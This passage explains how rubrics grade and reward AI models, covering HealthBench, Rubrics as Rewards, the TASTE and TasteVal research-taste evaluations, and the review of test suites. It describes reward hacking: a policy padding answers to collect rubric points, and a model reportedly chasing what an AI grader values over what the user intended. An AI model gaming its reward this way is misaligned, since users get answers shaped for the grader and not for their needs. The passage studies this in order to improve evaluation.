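The answer earns 14 of the 20 positive points available, or 70%. If it had also told him he could wait until next week to see a doctor should his arm recover, the last criterion would apply and the score would drop to 30%. The advice about aspirin does not lower the score, even though aspirin can worsen strokes caused by bleeding, because the rubric's writer did not think of that risk. The rubric has the same weakness as the tests that included no case with a remainder.

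Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Another physician might give 6 points for identifying the stroke and 4 for noting the time, which would raise the same answer's score to 80%.

A rubric makes grading much easier. A rater without medical training may not know how good an answer is overall, but can see whether it tells the user to call an ambulance. Planted bugs helped raters in the CriticGPT study in a similar way, by giving them something specific to look for. Once a physician has written a rubric, an AI grader can apply it to any number of answers.

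OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The model's verdicts matched the physicians' about as well as the physicians' matched each other's, and the model did better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. The comparison did not cover the many thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, and it could not reveal criteria that the physicians had left out.

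### Training on rubrics

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but a score can also serve as a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to produce rubrics in the quantities that training requires. A language model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, each with a title, a description and a weight. It sorts them into four categories:

| Category | What it covers |
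|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks, without which the answer is invalid |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness |
| Optional | Style or extra depth |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes and things that answers often leave out |

The policy then writes answers, an AI grader scores them against the rubric, and GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring ones. In medicine, this raised HealthBench scores by up to about 30% relative to training on an AI judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that do well under rubric grading.

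Human knowledge enters this process mainly through the reference answer. The model's instructions describe the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive", so a danger missing from the reference may also be missing from the rubric. Other projects involve experts more closely. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject specialists to train agents. Contractors also write rubrics for a living, including the linguist whose project ended when the model became too good.

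Bansal's title calls the rewards "dense" because a rubric can give partial credit. On a hard question where every attempt would fail an all-or-nothing test, one flawed answer might score 70% on a rubric and another 30%, so GRPO can still reinforce the better one.

Rubrics can also fill gaps left by automatic checks. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have written mathematics rubrics that, like step labels, penalise bad reasoning behind correct answers. The survey also describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

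A policy can exploit a rubric by writing more. Suppose each extra sentence in a medical answer has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion worth 4 points and a 2% chance of triggering a penalty of 8. On average, the sentence adds

0.2 × 4 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.64 points

so the policy learns to keep adding sentences, whether or not they help this user. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* allow for a criterion that rewards brevity, but classify it as optional. If it has a low weight, a few extra points from a longer answer will outweigh it.

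Users of the latest models have complained of something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's training to connect the behaviour to rubrics. The behaviour may also have other causes, unlike the reward hacking that DeepSeek measured.

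### Choosing between research proposals

Some work is hard to grade with either tests or rubrics. A research proposal cannot be tested until somebody carries it out, and experts may not be able to list what makes one promising. The task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

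The researchers' first judgements agreed with each other 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion agreed with those of researchers outside that discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other, and limited how often a single proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, for which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

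Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched 60% of the labels at its maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With 92 pairs, 60% is only narrowly better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

The models had the same rubric as the researchers, with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. The models focused on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Changing the order of the proposals also shifted the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 points.

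The 77% measures agreement, on pairs selected because they were likely to produce it. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The researchers had only 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussions. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

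Models do much better when experiments determine the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The score depended on the quality of the results and the amount of computing used. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing an interesting problem, but TasteVal supplies the problem. That choice is closer to what TASTE measures, and no experiment can score it in a few days.

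### Checking the checks

An expert who writes criteria in advance, instead of judging answers one at a time, can spend a day on a test suite that will grade thousands of programs, and can try it on programs already known to be right or wrong. Correcting a bad test corrects every later grade that depends on it. But until someone notices the mistake, the test misjudges every program in the same way.

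A test suite that catches every known mistake can still miss others. DeepSeek checked its tests against errors from past human submissions, but a policy that makes millions of attempts may make errors that no person has made. Developers therefore also need people to examine answers that have passed, as the maintainers did in METR's study, and write new tests for the faults they find. Anthropic collected comparisons of its latest models for a similar reason.

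Suppose 5% of the programs that pass their tests have a fault the tests don't cover. A reviewer who always recognises such faults has a 95% chance of finding at least one among 60 programs. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance, and would need to read about 120 programs to reach 95%. If the reviewer does not know to look for the fault, as with the aspirin, reading more programs will not help.
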